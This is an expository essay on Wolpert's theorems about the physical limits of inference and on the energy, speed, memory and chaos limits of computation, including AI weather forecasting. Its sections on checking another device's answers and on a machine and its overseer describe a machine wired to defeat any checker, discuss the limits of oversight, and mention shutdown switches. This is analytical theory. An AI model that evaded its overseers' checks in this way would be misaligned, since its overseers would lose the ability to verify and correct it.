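Here n is the number of values that Γ can have. The slightly faulty sensor scores 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998 for the weather. For its own lamp, every device scores +1 on "Is it on?" and −1 on "Is it off?", an average of 0, which is the same as guessing the weather by tossing a coin. Accepting less than certainty therefore lets the sensor's reports about rain count, but the sensor still answers "Is it off?" wrongly every time.

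*A Formalizable Proof of the No-Supervenience Theorem* (Reason, 2023) uses a simplified inference device to argue that no physicalist theory can describe a self-aware reasoner. This conclusion goes far beyond Proposition 1 and relies on a much stricter standard, under which an inference is reliable only if logic alone guarantees it. Wolpert's devices have to be right only in the histories that the laws of physics allow, and the four-history sensor meets this standard.

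### Must a device answer both questions?

The proof also needs the rule that a device must be able to answer both "Is it?" and "Is it not?". Without that rule, every device would infer its own conclusion. Wolpert calls the requirement that a device answer several questions about a quantity "seemingly innocuous" and acknowledges that many of his results depend on it. He defends it by arguing that people who have really observed something can answer any such question about it. For example, someone who has seen that the sky is blue can also say that it is not green.

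Many formal theories of knowledge describe what an agent knows by listing which histories the agent cannot tell apart. The 2017 paper gives the example of a rock on the moon, which is warm in sunlight and cold in shade. Such a theory can count the rock as knowing whether the sun is shining on it. These theories imply, too, that anyone who knows the product of two huge primes also knows the primes. Wolpert avoids both results by defining knowledge in terms of the ability to answer questions correctly.

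The lamp cannot infer its own state, even though a lit lamp is perfect evidence that the lamp is lit. It answers "Is the lamp off?" incorrectly only because "on" has to mean "yes" for every question. Anyone who knew that this answer was always wrong could reverse it and learn the truth. Wolpert makes a related point that mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, can be as high as possible for a device that is certain to answer incorrectly. Proposition 1 therefore limits what a device can correctly answer in a fixed code, but not how much a reader could learn from the device.

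An appendix to *Physical limits of inference* considers changing the code so that the device's conclusion can take many values and name the value of Γ directly, with some rule for translating one into the other. If users may pick the rule to suit each case, the lamp does infer itself, because they can read "on" as "on". Wolpert finds this unsatisfying because it leaves open what the device's conclusion means. If the device has to succeed under every rule, the contradiction returns, because the reversing rule is one of them. Another option is to ask for the binary digits of a value. Ten digits would be enough for the numbers from 0 to 1,000, in place of 1,001 probes, but the device would still have to answer several questions about one quantity. A fixed code seems a fair demand for a device that other people consult.

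The model also assumes that a device always gives an answer. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, an earlier version of the theory published in a journal in 2001, Wolpert infers that human intelligence is "guaranteed to be wrong sometimes". That overstates the result. A person who declines to answer "Will your answer be no?" has not answered correctly but has not made a mistake either, and many people will never face such a question.

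This earlier paper also shows that no computer of the kind it describes can take every yes-or-no question about its own output, let alone answer them all. Each output names a question and gives an answer, so a computer that can take two yes-or-no questions has four possible outputs. For any group of these four, there is a question of whether the computer's output will belong to it. That makes 2⁴ = 16 questions, but the computer can take only two. In general, a computer with n possible outputs can take at most n questions, while there are 2ⁿ questions about its output, which is always more than n, even for infinite n.

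### The link with the halting theorem

Proposition 1 is a diagonal argument, and Wolpert presents it as the counterpart of the halting theorem for inference devices. To connect the two, he supposes that someone has built a Turing machine. Its starting tape determines its run, the infinite sequence of its later states and tapes. He then defines an inference device whose setup consists of a starting tape and a probe of the form "Is the run exactly this one?". Its conclusion is +1 for yes and −1 for no. This device infers the run, so Wolpert treats it as equivalent to the Turing machine. By Proposition 1, there is a quantity that the device does not infer.

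The analogy with the halting problem is fairly loose. No Turing machine can solve that problem, whereas Proposition 1 only gives a separate question for each device, and a different device may well infer the answer. The model also doesn't explain how a device arrives at its conclusion. Wolpert defines the conclusion as the true answer about an infinite run, which no ordinary computer could check in full.

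The inference result is more robust in two other respects. Unlike program D, an inference device needs no description of itself. Also, a finite table can record whether each program in a finite list halts, but no table can give the rain sensor a correct answer to "Is the lamp off?", even with only four histories, because both possible entries are wrong.

Wolpert extends the comparison to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest input that makes a given Turing machine print a given text. His analogue, inference complexity, measures how much of the history a setup has to fix. It is the sum of −log₂ p over all probes, where p is the probability of the most likely setup that guarantees a right answer to that probe. If the four histories are equally likely, each switch position of the rain sensor has a probability of one half, so each of the two probes adds one bit, and inferring the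 weather has a complexity of two bits. For the device with a separate setup for each history, each probe adds two bits, for a total of four. This device can infer more quantities than the sensor, but only because choosing its setup fixes the entire history.

### Limits on measuring a system from inside

In 1995, Thomas Breuer proved a related theorem about self-measurement, which states that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. Because the system includes more than the observer, at least two of its states leave the observer in exactly the same state, so the observer cannot tell which of them is actual. Like Wolpert's theorem, Breuer's holds for classical and quantum systems and for deterministic and random laws. But it involves no reversed question, and it applies only to an observer that is a proper part of the system, whereas Wolpert's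 device can be the whole universe. Breuer's theorem limits how much detail a part can register about the whole, while Wolpert's limits which answers a device can give, however much detail it has.

Both theorems leave open whether an observer could learn everything about some separate object. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, study this in a model where the observer and the object both consist of classical particles that obey deterministic laws. The observer's record is part of its own physical state, such as its position, and the observer learns about the object through an interaction that links the object's state to that record. The information in the record depends on the measuring system's initial state, and no interaction in the model can make that initial state more informative.

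Gonda and colleagues consider an observer that uses its complete physical state as its record but has only partial information about how the measuring system started. They show that this observer can learn at most half of the object's variables. For a single particle, it might learn the position but not also the momentum. This resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although the model contains no quantum mechanics.

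Position and momentum are ordinary physical quantities, unlike the specially constructed question in Proposition 1, so this limit is much harder to dismiss as a trick. It is also less general, because it depends on the interactions the model allows and on the observer's starting information, while Wolpert's theorem holds under any physical laws. In the model, observers also face tighter limits in predicting an object's later state than in working out its earlier one. Wolpert's definition cannot express that difference because it leaves out time.

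## What two devices can know about each other and do to each other

A second device can often answer a question that the first gets wrong. The rain sensor gives the wrong answer to "Is the lamp off?" about its own lamp, but a camera pointed at the lamp can get it right. *Physical limits of inference* shows, however, that two devices cannot both be guaranteed to answer the questions the other gets wrong if each can have any setup regardless of the other's setup.

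### Why two independent devices cannot infer each other

Suppose that Alice and Bob must each answer a question at 11 o'clock. Bob's question is "Is Alice answering 'yes'?" and Alice's is "Is Bob answering 'no'?". Bob is right only if they give the same answer, and Alice is right only if they give different answers, so at least one of them must be wrong. Wolpert uses this example to illustrate what he calls the second Laplace's demon theorem (Theorem 1 of *Physical limits of inference*).

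The theorem applies to distinguishable devices, meaning devices for which every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. In symbols, for every setup $x_1$ of device 1 and every setup $x_2$ of device 2, there is a history $u$ with

$$X_1(u) = x_1 \quad \text{and} \quad X_2(u) = x_2$$

Thermostats in two separate houses are distinguishable, but two lamps worked by one switch are not. One device infers another if it weakly infers the other's conclusion, which means it has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is the other's conclusion 'yes'?" and a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is the other's conclusion 'no'?".

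Theorem 1 states that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other. The proof supposes that they can:

1. Device 1 can answer "Is device 2's conclusion 'no'?", so it has a setup that guarantees $Y_1 = -Y_2$.
2. Device 2 can answer "Is device 1's conclusion 'yes'?", so it has a setup that guarantees $Y_2 = Y_1$.
3. The devices are distinguishable, so some history contains both of these setups. In that history $Y_1 = -Y_2 = -Y_1$, which is impossible.

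Wolpert's own illustration is a grid with a purple particle and a yellow particle at each location, each with its spin up or down. Each location counts as one possible history. The purple device's setup is the row, and its conclusion is the purple spin, with "up" meaning "yes". The yellow device's setup is the column, and its conclusion is the yellow spin. Every row crosses every column, so the devices are distinguishable. The smallest useful grid has four locations:

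| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | purple up, yellow up | purple down, yellow down |
| Row 2 | purple up, yellow down | purple down, yellow up |

The purple device correctly answers "Is the yellow spin up?" throughout row 1, where the spins match, and "Is the yellow spin down?" throughout row 2, where they differ. It therefore infers the yellow device. For the yellow device to infer the purple one, the spins would have to match throughout one column and differ throughout another. But every column crosses both rows, so each contains a match and a difference, and the yellow device can't infer the purple one. A bigger grid wouldn't help, because a row of matches and a column of differences always share a location.

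The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told *Scientific American*, in "Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All", that it had "always seemed pretty obvious" that being part of the universe constrains a predictor. That is a fair comment on Proposition 1, the limit on a single device, where the troublesome question comes from the device's own answer. Theorem 1 is less obvious, because one device's conclusion looks like an ordinary fact that another device might find out.

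Theorem 1 does not hold for devices that are not distinguishable. Suppose two rain sensors share one switch. The first sensor's lamp lights when it is raining, whatever the switch position. The second sensor's lamp also lights when it is raining if the switch is in position a, but lights when it is dry if the switch is in position b. The lamps match in position a and differ in position b, so each sensor infers the other. There is no contradiction because the switch cannot be in both positions at once.

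Three devices can also infer one another in a circle, with A inferring B, B inferring C and C inferring A, even if every pair of them is distinguishable. The example printed in *Physical limits of inference* gives one device a constant answer, which the definition of a device forbids. In the four histories below, no device's answer is constant, and each device has a setup in which its answer always matches the next device's and a setup in which it always differs.

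| History | A's setup | B's setup | C's setup | A's answer | B's answer | C's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | match | match | match | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | match | differ | differ | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | differ | match | differ | yes | no | no |
| 4 | differ | differ | match | no | yes | no |

Any two of the setups can occur in any combination, but together they fix the third, because the number of devices set to "differ" is always even. If all three setups were free at once, someone could set A to "differ" and the other two to "match", and A's answer would have to differ from itself. Wolpert proves that no circle of any length is possible when all the setups are free at once.

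### Strong inference and universal devices

Weak inference concerns the answer another device gives, whatever its setup happens to be. Sometimes people want to know how a device would answer under a setup of their choosing. A universal Turing machine can do something like this for other Turing machines. Wolpert's counterpart is strong inference, in which one device can fix any setup of another and correctly infer what the other then concludes. Device 1 strongly infers device 2 if, for every setup $x_2$ and each of the two probes $f$ of $Y_2$, it has a setup $x_1$ that guarantees

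$$X_2 = x_2 \quad \text{and} \quad Y_1 = f(Y_2)$$

For example, as part of her own setup, an analyst might choose the weather data that a forecasting program receives and then predict the program's output. If she can do this correctly for all possible data and for both questions about the output, she strongly infers the program, even if the program is wrong about the weather. If the program weakly infers the weather, she does too, because she can set it up suitably and copy its output. Strong inference is also transitive, so anyone who strongly infers the analyst strongly infers the program.

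Theorem 3 states that no two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. If they could, then for any setup a of device 1, device 2 would have a setup b that puts device 1 in a and makes their answers differ. Device 1 would also have a setup c that puts device 2 in b and makes their answers match. In any history where device 1 is in setup c, device 2 would be in setup b, so the answers would both match and differ, which is a contradiction. A circle of strong inference is also impossible, because each device in it would strongly infer the others.

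Wolpert calls a device universal if it can strongly infer every other device on some list and weakly infer every quantity on it. By Theorem 3, a list can have at most one universal device, and it may have none. A universal device can't infer its own conclusion, so the list has to leave that out. It also may not be able to infer all the other devices simultaneously, because it may need one setup to infer one device's conclusion and an incompatible setup to infer another's.

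Wolpert jokingly calls these limits a "monotheism theorem". The name covers Theorem 3 and a consequence of Theorem 1, which is that at most one device whose setup is independent of all the others' can infer all of them. In *Inferring the Limits on Reality*, Ananthaswamy (2015) quotes him as saying, "There cannot be two gods, both of which can perfectly observe everything". The theorems allow at most one such device, but they do not show that one exists.

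The same article also overstates the result when it describes Wolpert as proving that a device cannot know both its own answer to a question and another device's answer to it. By Proposition 1, a device already cannot infer its own answer. Theorem 1 allows it to infer the other's, and only rules out each device inferring the other's answer. Ananthaswamy also treats Laplace's demon today and the demon tomorrow as two devices, and concludes that today's demon can't be certain what tomorrow's will know, which does not follow either. If the two are distinguishable, today's demon might infer tomorrow's answer, or tomorrow's might remember today's, but both cannot be guaranteed.

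### Copies

Two devices are copies in Wolpert's sense if the same answers are possible under the same setups once their labels are matched up. Two computers of the same model running the same program are copies. So are the purple and yellow devices in the small grid, since each has two setups and can give either answer in both. So one device can weakly infer its own copy, even when the two are distinguishable.

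A finite device can't strongly infer a copy of itself. To strongly infer another device, a device needs at least two setups for each of the other's, one that makes their answers match and one that makes them differ. It therefore needs at least twice as many setups as the other device, but a finite device has the same number as its copy. An infinite device can strongly infer a copy. For example, two devices could each have setups numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and answer "no" in odd-numbered setups and "yes" in even-numbered ones. If setups 1 and 2 of device 1 put device 2 in setup 1, setups 3 and 4 put it in setup 2, and so on, then each pair has one setup where the answers match and one where they differ.

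The same computer on Monday and on Tuesday also counts as two devices, which are copies if it can perform the same computations on both days. Wolpert infers that only an infinite physical device can ever be universal, and only at one moment. He calls this, again as a joke, an "intelligent design theorem".

For finite machines, the counting argument sets only a mild requirement. A setup chosen from twice as many possibilities takes only one more binary digit to specify, so emulating a machine whose setup takes 1,000 digits requires a machine whose setup takes at least 1,001. Meeting this minimum does not guarantee that a suitable emulator exists or would be practical to run.

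### Forcing a value and knowing it

In Wolpert's terms, a device semi-controls a quantity if, for each value the quantity can have, some setup of the device guarantees that value. For example, suppose a plant operator has two levers, one that always opens a valve and one that always shuts it. If the levers have lost their labels and she has no gauge, she can still force the valve open or shut, but she doesn't know which she has done.

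Control also requires the device's conclusion to be right. For every probe $f$ of the quantity $\Gamma$ and each answer $b$, some setup must guarantee

$$Y = f(\Gamma) = b$$

The operator therefore needs at least four setups to control the valve, because she must be able to open or shut it while correctly answering either "Is it open?" or "Is it shut?".

A device that controls a quantity also weakly infers it, so the earlier limits carry over. No device controls its own conclusion, and no two distinguishable devices control each other. These limits still allow semi-control, which is the ability to force a quantity to take each of its possible values. A program may well have one setup that makes its display read "yes" and another that makes it read "no". It fails to control the display only because it can't also answer "Is my answer 'no'?" correctly. Two people can likewise each hold the switch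 to the other's lamp, so that each can force the other's conclusion while the switches remain independent.

Forcing each other's setups is much harder. According to Theorem 5, if two devices semi-control each other's setups, then the two setups are the same setup with different labels. For any setup a of device 1, some setup b of device 2 forces it, so every history that contains b also contains a. Some setup c of device 1 forces b in turn, so every history that contains c also contains b, and therefore a. A device has only one setup in any history, so c must be a, and a and b always occur together. The rain sensors with a shared switch are an example. They can infer each other, but neither can strongly infer the other.

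### When the answers only have to be probably right

All these theorems concern guarantees. For devices that make mistakes, Wolpert uses the accuracy measure from the previous section, the probability of a right answer minus that of a wrong one, averaged over the probes. When device 1 makes inferences about device 2, this becomes

$$\epsilon_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max_{x_1}\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2 \mid x_1] + \max_{x_1}\mathbb{E}[-Y_1Y_2 \mid x_1]\right)$$

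The product $Y_1Y_2$ is +1 when the answers match and −1 when they differ. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, averaged over the two questions, the device's accuracy is $2p - 1$. An accuracy of 1/2 therefore means 75% of the answers are right.

Theorem 1 hardly restricts devices that may make occasional errors. Suppose two devices each have setups 1 and 2, and their answers match when both are in setup 1 and differ otherwise. Both are in setup 1 in 94% of cases, and each of the other three combinations occurs in 2%. Every combination is possible, so the devices are distinguishable. A device in setup 1 correctly answers "Is the other's answer 'yes'?" about 98% of the time, since the answers match in 94 of every 96 such cases. In setup 2 it always answers "Is the other's answer 'no'?" correctly. Averaged over the two questions, each device's accuracy is about 99%. Wolpert shows that examples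 of this kind can bring both devices' accuracies arbitrarily close to 1.

The example works because the setups are strongly correlated. If each device has two setups, all equally likely and statistically independent, the product of the accuracies is at most 1/4. To see why, let $g_{ij}$ be the average of $Y_1Y_2$ when device 1 is in setup $i$ and device 2 is in setup $j$. Then

$$\epsilon_1 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left|g_{11} + g_{12} - g_{21} - g_{22}\right|, \qquad \epsilon_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left|g_{11} + g_{21} - g_{12} - g_{22}\right|$$

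With $d = g_{11} - g_{22}$ and $e = g_{12} - g_{21}$, these are $|d + e|/4$ and $|d - e|/4$, so

$$\epsilon_1\epsilon_2 = \frac{|d^2 - e^2|}{16} \le \frac{4}{16} = \frac{1}{4}$$

because neither $d$ nor $e$ can be larger than 2 or smaller than −2. The same formulas imply that the two accuracies add up to at most 1. One device can be right about the other all the time while the other does no better than chance, as in the small grid with its four locations equally likely. Or both can be right 75% of the time. The devices in the previous example do exactly that if all four combinations of setups are equally likely. Each then answers one question perfectly and guesses at the other.

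The bound weakens quickly when the setups are not equally likely. If the setups are still independent but each device is in setup 2 only 10% of the time, the product can reach 0.81, with each device right 95% of the time.

Wolpert notes that a limit on a product resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but that his framework has no measure of distance or time in which to state that principle. The bound applies to accuracies, although Ananthaswamy describes it as applying to probabilities of being correct. If two devices are each right 75% of the time, the product of those probabilities is about 0.56.

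If device A strongly infers device B, and B infers the weather perfectly, then A infers the weather too. But this guarantee can fail if B makes even small errors. Wolpert constructs a case in which B is right about some quantity 99% of the time or more, yet A does no better than a coin toss. Device A can fix any setup of B and infer B's answer, but only in rare histories, and in those B's answers are no better than guesses. An inspector who reproduces a machine's behaviour perfectly under unusual test conditions could be in a similar position.

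### Checking another device's answers

An overseer may care more about whether a machine's answer is right than about what the answer is. To study this, Wolpert adds a third component to some devices, a question $Q$, and calls them self-aware. The term means only that the device's state specifies which question it is answering. One device corrects a self-aware device if it has at least one setup in which it concludes "yes" when the other's answer is right and "no" when it is wrong.

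Even so, by Proposition 7, no device corrects every self-aware device. For any device chosen as the checker, Wolpert constructs a self-aware device that is right exactly when the checker's conclusion is "no". For example, a machine that does sums could be wired to give the wrong total if the checker's verdict is "right" and the correct total if the verdict is "wrong". Strictly, the device in the printed proof breaks one of the paper's conditions, because its answer settles which question it is asking and the definition requires every combination of question and answer to be possible. The idea of the proof still holds, and the machine that does sums illustrates it.

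This is another contrapredictive device, and it has the same weaknesses. The machine's output has to depend on the verdict, so a checker who waits until the machine has printed its total before deciding can't be defeated this way. In Wolpert's model, any suitable function of the history counts as a device, including one whose "answer" depends on a later verdict, but nobody could build a machine that prints such an answer before the verdict is given. As with the lamp's answer about itself, anyone who knew that the verdict was always wrong could reverse it. Proposition 7 is a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether a given checker can check the machines it is actually used on.

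A related limit applies to the questions available to each device. If a self-aware device has n possible questions and can give either answer to each, there are 2n combinations of question and answer. Another device needs at least 2n questions of its own to have one about each combination. Two devices with finitely many questions therefore can't both cover all of each other's combinations, since each would need at least twice as many questions as the other. The device with more questions may still be able to cover all of the other's combinations.

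### A machine and its overseer

The theorems apply equally to people and machines. Either Alice or Bob could be a computer, and an inspector with a laptop can count as one device. So they give no reason to think that machines in particular are beyond human understanding, or that machines can't predict people.

Theorem 1 allows weak inference between two distinguishable devices in at most one direction. If an overseer can weakly infer a machine's conclusion, the machine can't weakly infer the overseer's. The theorem equally allows the machine to infer the overseer's conclusion, or neither to infer the other's. An argument from Theorem 1 that an overseer can never be sure what a machine will conclude therefore needs a further premise, such as that the machine can weakly infer the overseer's conclusion.

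In practice, the overseer and the machine are often not distinguishable, because the overseer chooses the machine's program and inputs. Theorem 1 then doesn't apply, and Theorem 3 still allows the overseer to strongly infer the machine. Whether that is feasible depends on the machine's size and speed, which Wolpert's definitions leave out.

Mutual prediction is also possible if the predictions don't have to be guaranteed correct. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies artificial agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are learning about and predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. These agents can predict one another consistently if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to how the others really behave. This is compatible with Theorem 1 because an agent can hold consistent beliefs about another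 without being guaranteed to answer every question about it correctly.

Supervising a machine also involves more than inferring its answers. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that people often confuse oversight of AI systems with control, which they describe as exercised beforehand or in real time. Wolpert distinguishes control from semi-control, and an operator with a working power switch semi-controls whether a machine is running. She can shut it down without inferring anything about its conclusions. None of these theorems prevents that, but they don't ensure that the switch will work or that she will know when to use it.

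## Limits set by energy, speed, memory, chaos and undecidable physics

Wolpert's theorems hold under any laws of physics. The actual laws add limits on how fast a device can work, how much it can store and how little energy it can use. Most of these limits are too far beyond current engineering to affect any machine now running. Chaos is the main exception, since it already limits weather forecasting.

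### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that this must release heat. The basic laws never take two different states of an isolated system to the same later state, so the information about the bit's old value has to go somewhere. If it goes into another part of the computer's memory, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, it warms them. The least heat that erasing a bit can release is

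$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Landauer thought that real computations would have to expend this energy over and over. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a machine can compute anything computable in reversible steps, each of which leaves enough information to work out the state before it. Bennett's machine keeps a record of everything it does, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record without irreversibly erasing it. This saves energy but takes a lot of memory, because the record grows with every step.

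Even erasure need not waste energy. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, a paper that Wolpert co-wrote, describe a single particle in a cylinder, which stands for 1 in the top half and 0 in the bottom half. Slowly pushing a piston down to the middle erases the bit, since the particle must end up in the bottom half. Slowly withdrawing the piston then recovers all the work. If the piston moves too fast, some of the work is lost for good. The permanent loss, called entropy production, is

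$$EP = Q - (S_0 - S_1)$$

Here Q is the heat released, in units of kT ln 2, and S₀ and S₁ are the uncertainty about the device's state before and after, in bits. Erasing a completely unknown bit reduces the uncertainty from 1 to 0. A device that releases one unit of heat while erasing the bit permanently loses none of it, while one that releases five units permanently loses four.

Condon and colleagues propose counting this loss as a resource an algorithm uses, like running time. For example, a circuit that checks whether n random bits are all 1 can combine the bits in pairs and keep pairing the results, which takes about log₂ n rounds, or it can take the bits one at a time, which takes about n rounds. The fast circuit loses energy in proportion to n, but the slow one loses at most a fixed amount for any n. A device also wastes energy when its starting states do not follow the distribution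 it handles most efficiently. *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026) calls the resulting extra entropy the mismatch cost.

Experiments with microscopic particles and tiny magnets have confirmed Landauer's principle. But a device can reach the minimum energy dissipation it sets only by staying in equilibrium throughout, so *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) concludes that any computation completed in a finite time will dissipate more energy than this minimum.

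Current AI hardware uses far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), the chips that run AI models use 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, including memory and data transfer. Ten picojoules would be enough to erase about 3.5 billion bits at that limit. A single arithmetic operation involves many bits, so individual logic gates make a fairer comparison. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that these use roughly a thousand to a million times the limit each time they switch.

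Landauer's limit therefore doesn't constrain machines now. It could constrain conventional chips if they keep improving, though reversible designs could go below it. Electricity supply matters much sooner. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects about 950 in 2030.

### The cost of remembering what does not help prediction

A device that tracks its surroundings can also lose energy by remembering the wrong things. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider any physical system that responds to a changing signal. Its state carries some information about the signal's present value, which they call memory, and some about the next value, which they call predictive power. They prove that when the signal changes, the average work lost is

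$$W_{\text{lost}} = kT \ln 2 \times (I_{\text{memory}} - I_{\text{prediction}})$$

with both amounts of information in bits. They call the difference between the two "useless nostalgia".

For example, suppose that a molecular switch keeps an almost perfect record of which of two equally common chemicals surrounds it. Its memory is then about one bit. What it loses depends on how the chemicals alternate:

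- If the same chemical always stays, the record predicts the next moment perfectly and the switch loses almost nothing.
- If the next chemical is random, the record predicts nothing, and the switch loses about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules each time.
- If the chemical stays the same nine times in ten, the record gives 0.53 bits about the next moment. The other 0.47 bits cost about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The loss occurs because a match between the system and its surroundings is a resource that could do work. When the signal changes and the system's state carries less information about the new value, part of that resource disappears. The same reasoning adds a term for the nostalgia to Landauer's minimum for the heat released when bits are erased. A device with a memory can therefore approach Landauer's original limit only by predicting as well as possible.

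The proof assumes that the system does not affect the signal, so it does not cover a published wheat forecast that changes what farmers plant. The loss does not matter to a data centre, where other losses are vastly greater. It can matter inside living cells, because one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases only about 20 kT. One bit of nostalgia would use about a thirtieth of that, and Still and colleagues point out that some molecular motors come close to 100% efficiency.

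### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Energy also limits speed. In the 1990s Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest level, needs at least a time

$$\Delta t = \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E}$$

to move to a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. This allows at most about 6 × 10³³ changes of state per second for each joule. Unlike Landauer's limit, this one concerns the energy a machine contains while it computes, which it need not use up.

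Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the theorem to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have E = mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and could perform

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{50}$$

operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors would not increase the total, because each processor would run proportionally slower.

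Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. Its usual modern form is mc²/h, where h = 2πħ. For a kilogram, this gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd's own step from the theorem to a limit on computing is also open to question, because theorists have since described quantum designs whose steps need arbitrarily little energy.

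Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits storage. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for the same computer is much lower, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because he calculated how many states hot radiation in a litre could have. Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's bound. A one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold just 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about as much as 240 hard disks of 20 terabytes each.

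Lloyd's computer would be unusable as a laptop because its memory would be a plasma at almost 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit per atomic nucleus, and estimated that it could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Moving data in and out would still be slow, since reading 10²³ bits at a trillion bits per second would take about 3,000 years.

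At 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, a one-kilowatt AI chip performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations per second. A chip that reached 10¹⁶ operations per second would still be a trillion trillion times slower than Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter. The gap exists mainly because nearly all of a chip's energy is in the mass of its atoms and is not used for computing, and the chip uses huge numbers of electrons for each bit.

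The limits on speed and storage don't constrain today's machines, and problems with heat and control will probably stop engineers long before these limits do. But the limits do rule out some idealized computers. A machine of finite size and energy can't have a Turing machine's unlimited tape, and no desktop computer could store the position of every particle in the universe, as Laplace's demon would have to if it were part of the universe.

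### How far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows exponentially. If the initial error is ε₀ and errors double every τ days, the error after t days is

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0 \, 2^{t/\tau}$$

A forecast becomes useless once the error is as large as the whole range of possible values, L. Setting ε(t) = L and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

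$$t = \tau \log_2 \frac{L}{\varepsilon_0}$$

Suppose that errors double every two days and the initial error is one millionth of the range of possible values. A million is about 2²⁰, so the error takes 20 doublings, or 40 days, to grow as large as the range. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only ten doublings, or 20 days. A forecast for a year would need an initial error of about one part in 10⁵⁵.

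The atmosphere may be even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that in a system with many scales, from gusts to continental storms, smaller errors grow faster. If the first halving of the initial error extends a forecast by one day, and each later halving adds half as much time as the one before, the total gain will never reach two days. Forecasts would then have a finite horizon even with arbitrarily precise instruments. Meteorologists have usually put that horizon at about two weeks.

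Recent work with AI weather models has made that figure less certain. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) started from recorded weather and adjusted the starting conditions until forecasts by GraphCast, an AI model, matched the weather that followed. The average error after ten days was 86% smaller than before, and the forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days. But finding these starting conditions required knowing the later weather, so nobody can yet use them for real forecasts. The adjustments helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less, which suggests that some of them corrected GraphCast's own faults.

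Other researchers have found that AI models forecast well partly because they leave out the small scales. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, compared four versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps from one hour to 24 hours. Small errors grew rapidly in the one-hour version, much as Lorenz described, but not in the 24-hour version. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0. An AI model can apparently learn the average effect of small-scale weather without reproducing the errors that come from simulating it. This explains how forecasts can improve, but it doesn't establish how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted in principle.

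Hurricane forecasts have improved a great deal but remain far short of a two-week horizon. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reported that its AI model's three-day forecasts of a cyclone's path, strength and wind structure were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That one-day gain roughly matches a decade of earlier progress. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau and Renard, 2026), an outside comparison, found that FGN, a DeepMind model, predicted storm locations better than the leading European physics-based system for 90% of the 2025 storms evaluated. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, DeepMind's path forecasts beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by up to 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

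*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that errors in AI weather models double every 33 to 37 hours. If errors in a storm's path grew at that rate, then by the horizon formula, gaining a day would be equivalent to making the initial error nearly 40% smaller. Forecasts remain uncertain, and DeepMind now produces 1,000 possible courses for each storm. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lowell were the most accurate overall, but at first they shifted much more than the official ones.

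Chaos already limits what machines can predict, and faster computers extend the range of forecasts only slowly. It limits forecasts of particular events much more than forecasts of general patterns. For example, nobody can predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given afternoon next year, but it is easy to predict that January there will be colder than July.

### Physical systems that compute

Chaos would not prevent prediction if the starting state were known exactly. In *Unpredictability and undecidability in dynamical systems* (1990), the physicist Cristopher Moore described systems that cannot be predicted even then. He showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can carry out the steps of any Turing machine.

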